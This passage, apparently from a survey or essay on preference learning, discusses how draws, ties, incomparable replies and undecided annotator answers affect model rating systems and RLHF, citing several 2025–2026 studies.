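Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, report a result that seems to contradict Flanigan and Si's finding that dropping undecided answers is harmful. They studied websites where users compare two anonymous language models and declare a draw in 30–40% of cases. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by about 1–3% in relative terms. Leaving out the same number of comparisons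 at random made no difference.

The two findings are compatible. Flanigan and Si's learner is built with the correct interpretation of undecided answers, so dropping them wastes information. The rating systems' interpretation of draws seems to be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, judging by labels from another language model. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how likely a draw was.

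This pattern fits the idea of total support fairly well. If the question is easy, both models probably give much the same correct answer, so there is little reason to prefer either reply, even if one model is far better overall. A draw is then evidence about the question more than about the models. The pattern is only indirect evidence for total support, though, because the ratings are averages over many questions and users and don't measure the balance between two particular replies.

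In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do distinguish tied replies from incomparable ones. They arrange several replies to the same prompt in layers and draw links from better replies to worse ones. Tied replies share a layer, and so do incomparable ones, with no link between them. A missing link adds nothing to the training loss, so the language model doesn't learn a preference that isn't there. But it also learns nothing from two replies being incomparable, whereas Flanigan and Si's learner uses judgements of incomparability to estimate the weights.

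Better models of ties won't help if the person had no view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses with no preference behind them, and that researchers lack tools to tell these apart. Responses of the last kind express neither indifference nor conflict. Someone who hasn't read the two replies may click "undecided", and her answer would mislead a learner that took it as evidence about her weights.

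A program's uncertainty about what a person prefers is different from the person's own indecision. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes a way for a trained ranking program to decline to rank some pairs. Such a program may simply lack information about what people prefer, whereas another might predict with near certainty that the student is torn between law and philosophy. A hospital that wants its software to send hard cases to a committee would need to check for both the program's uncertainty and people's indecision.
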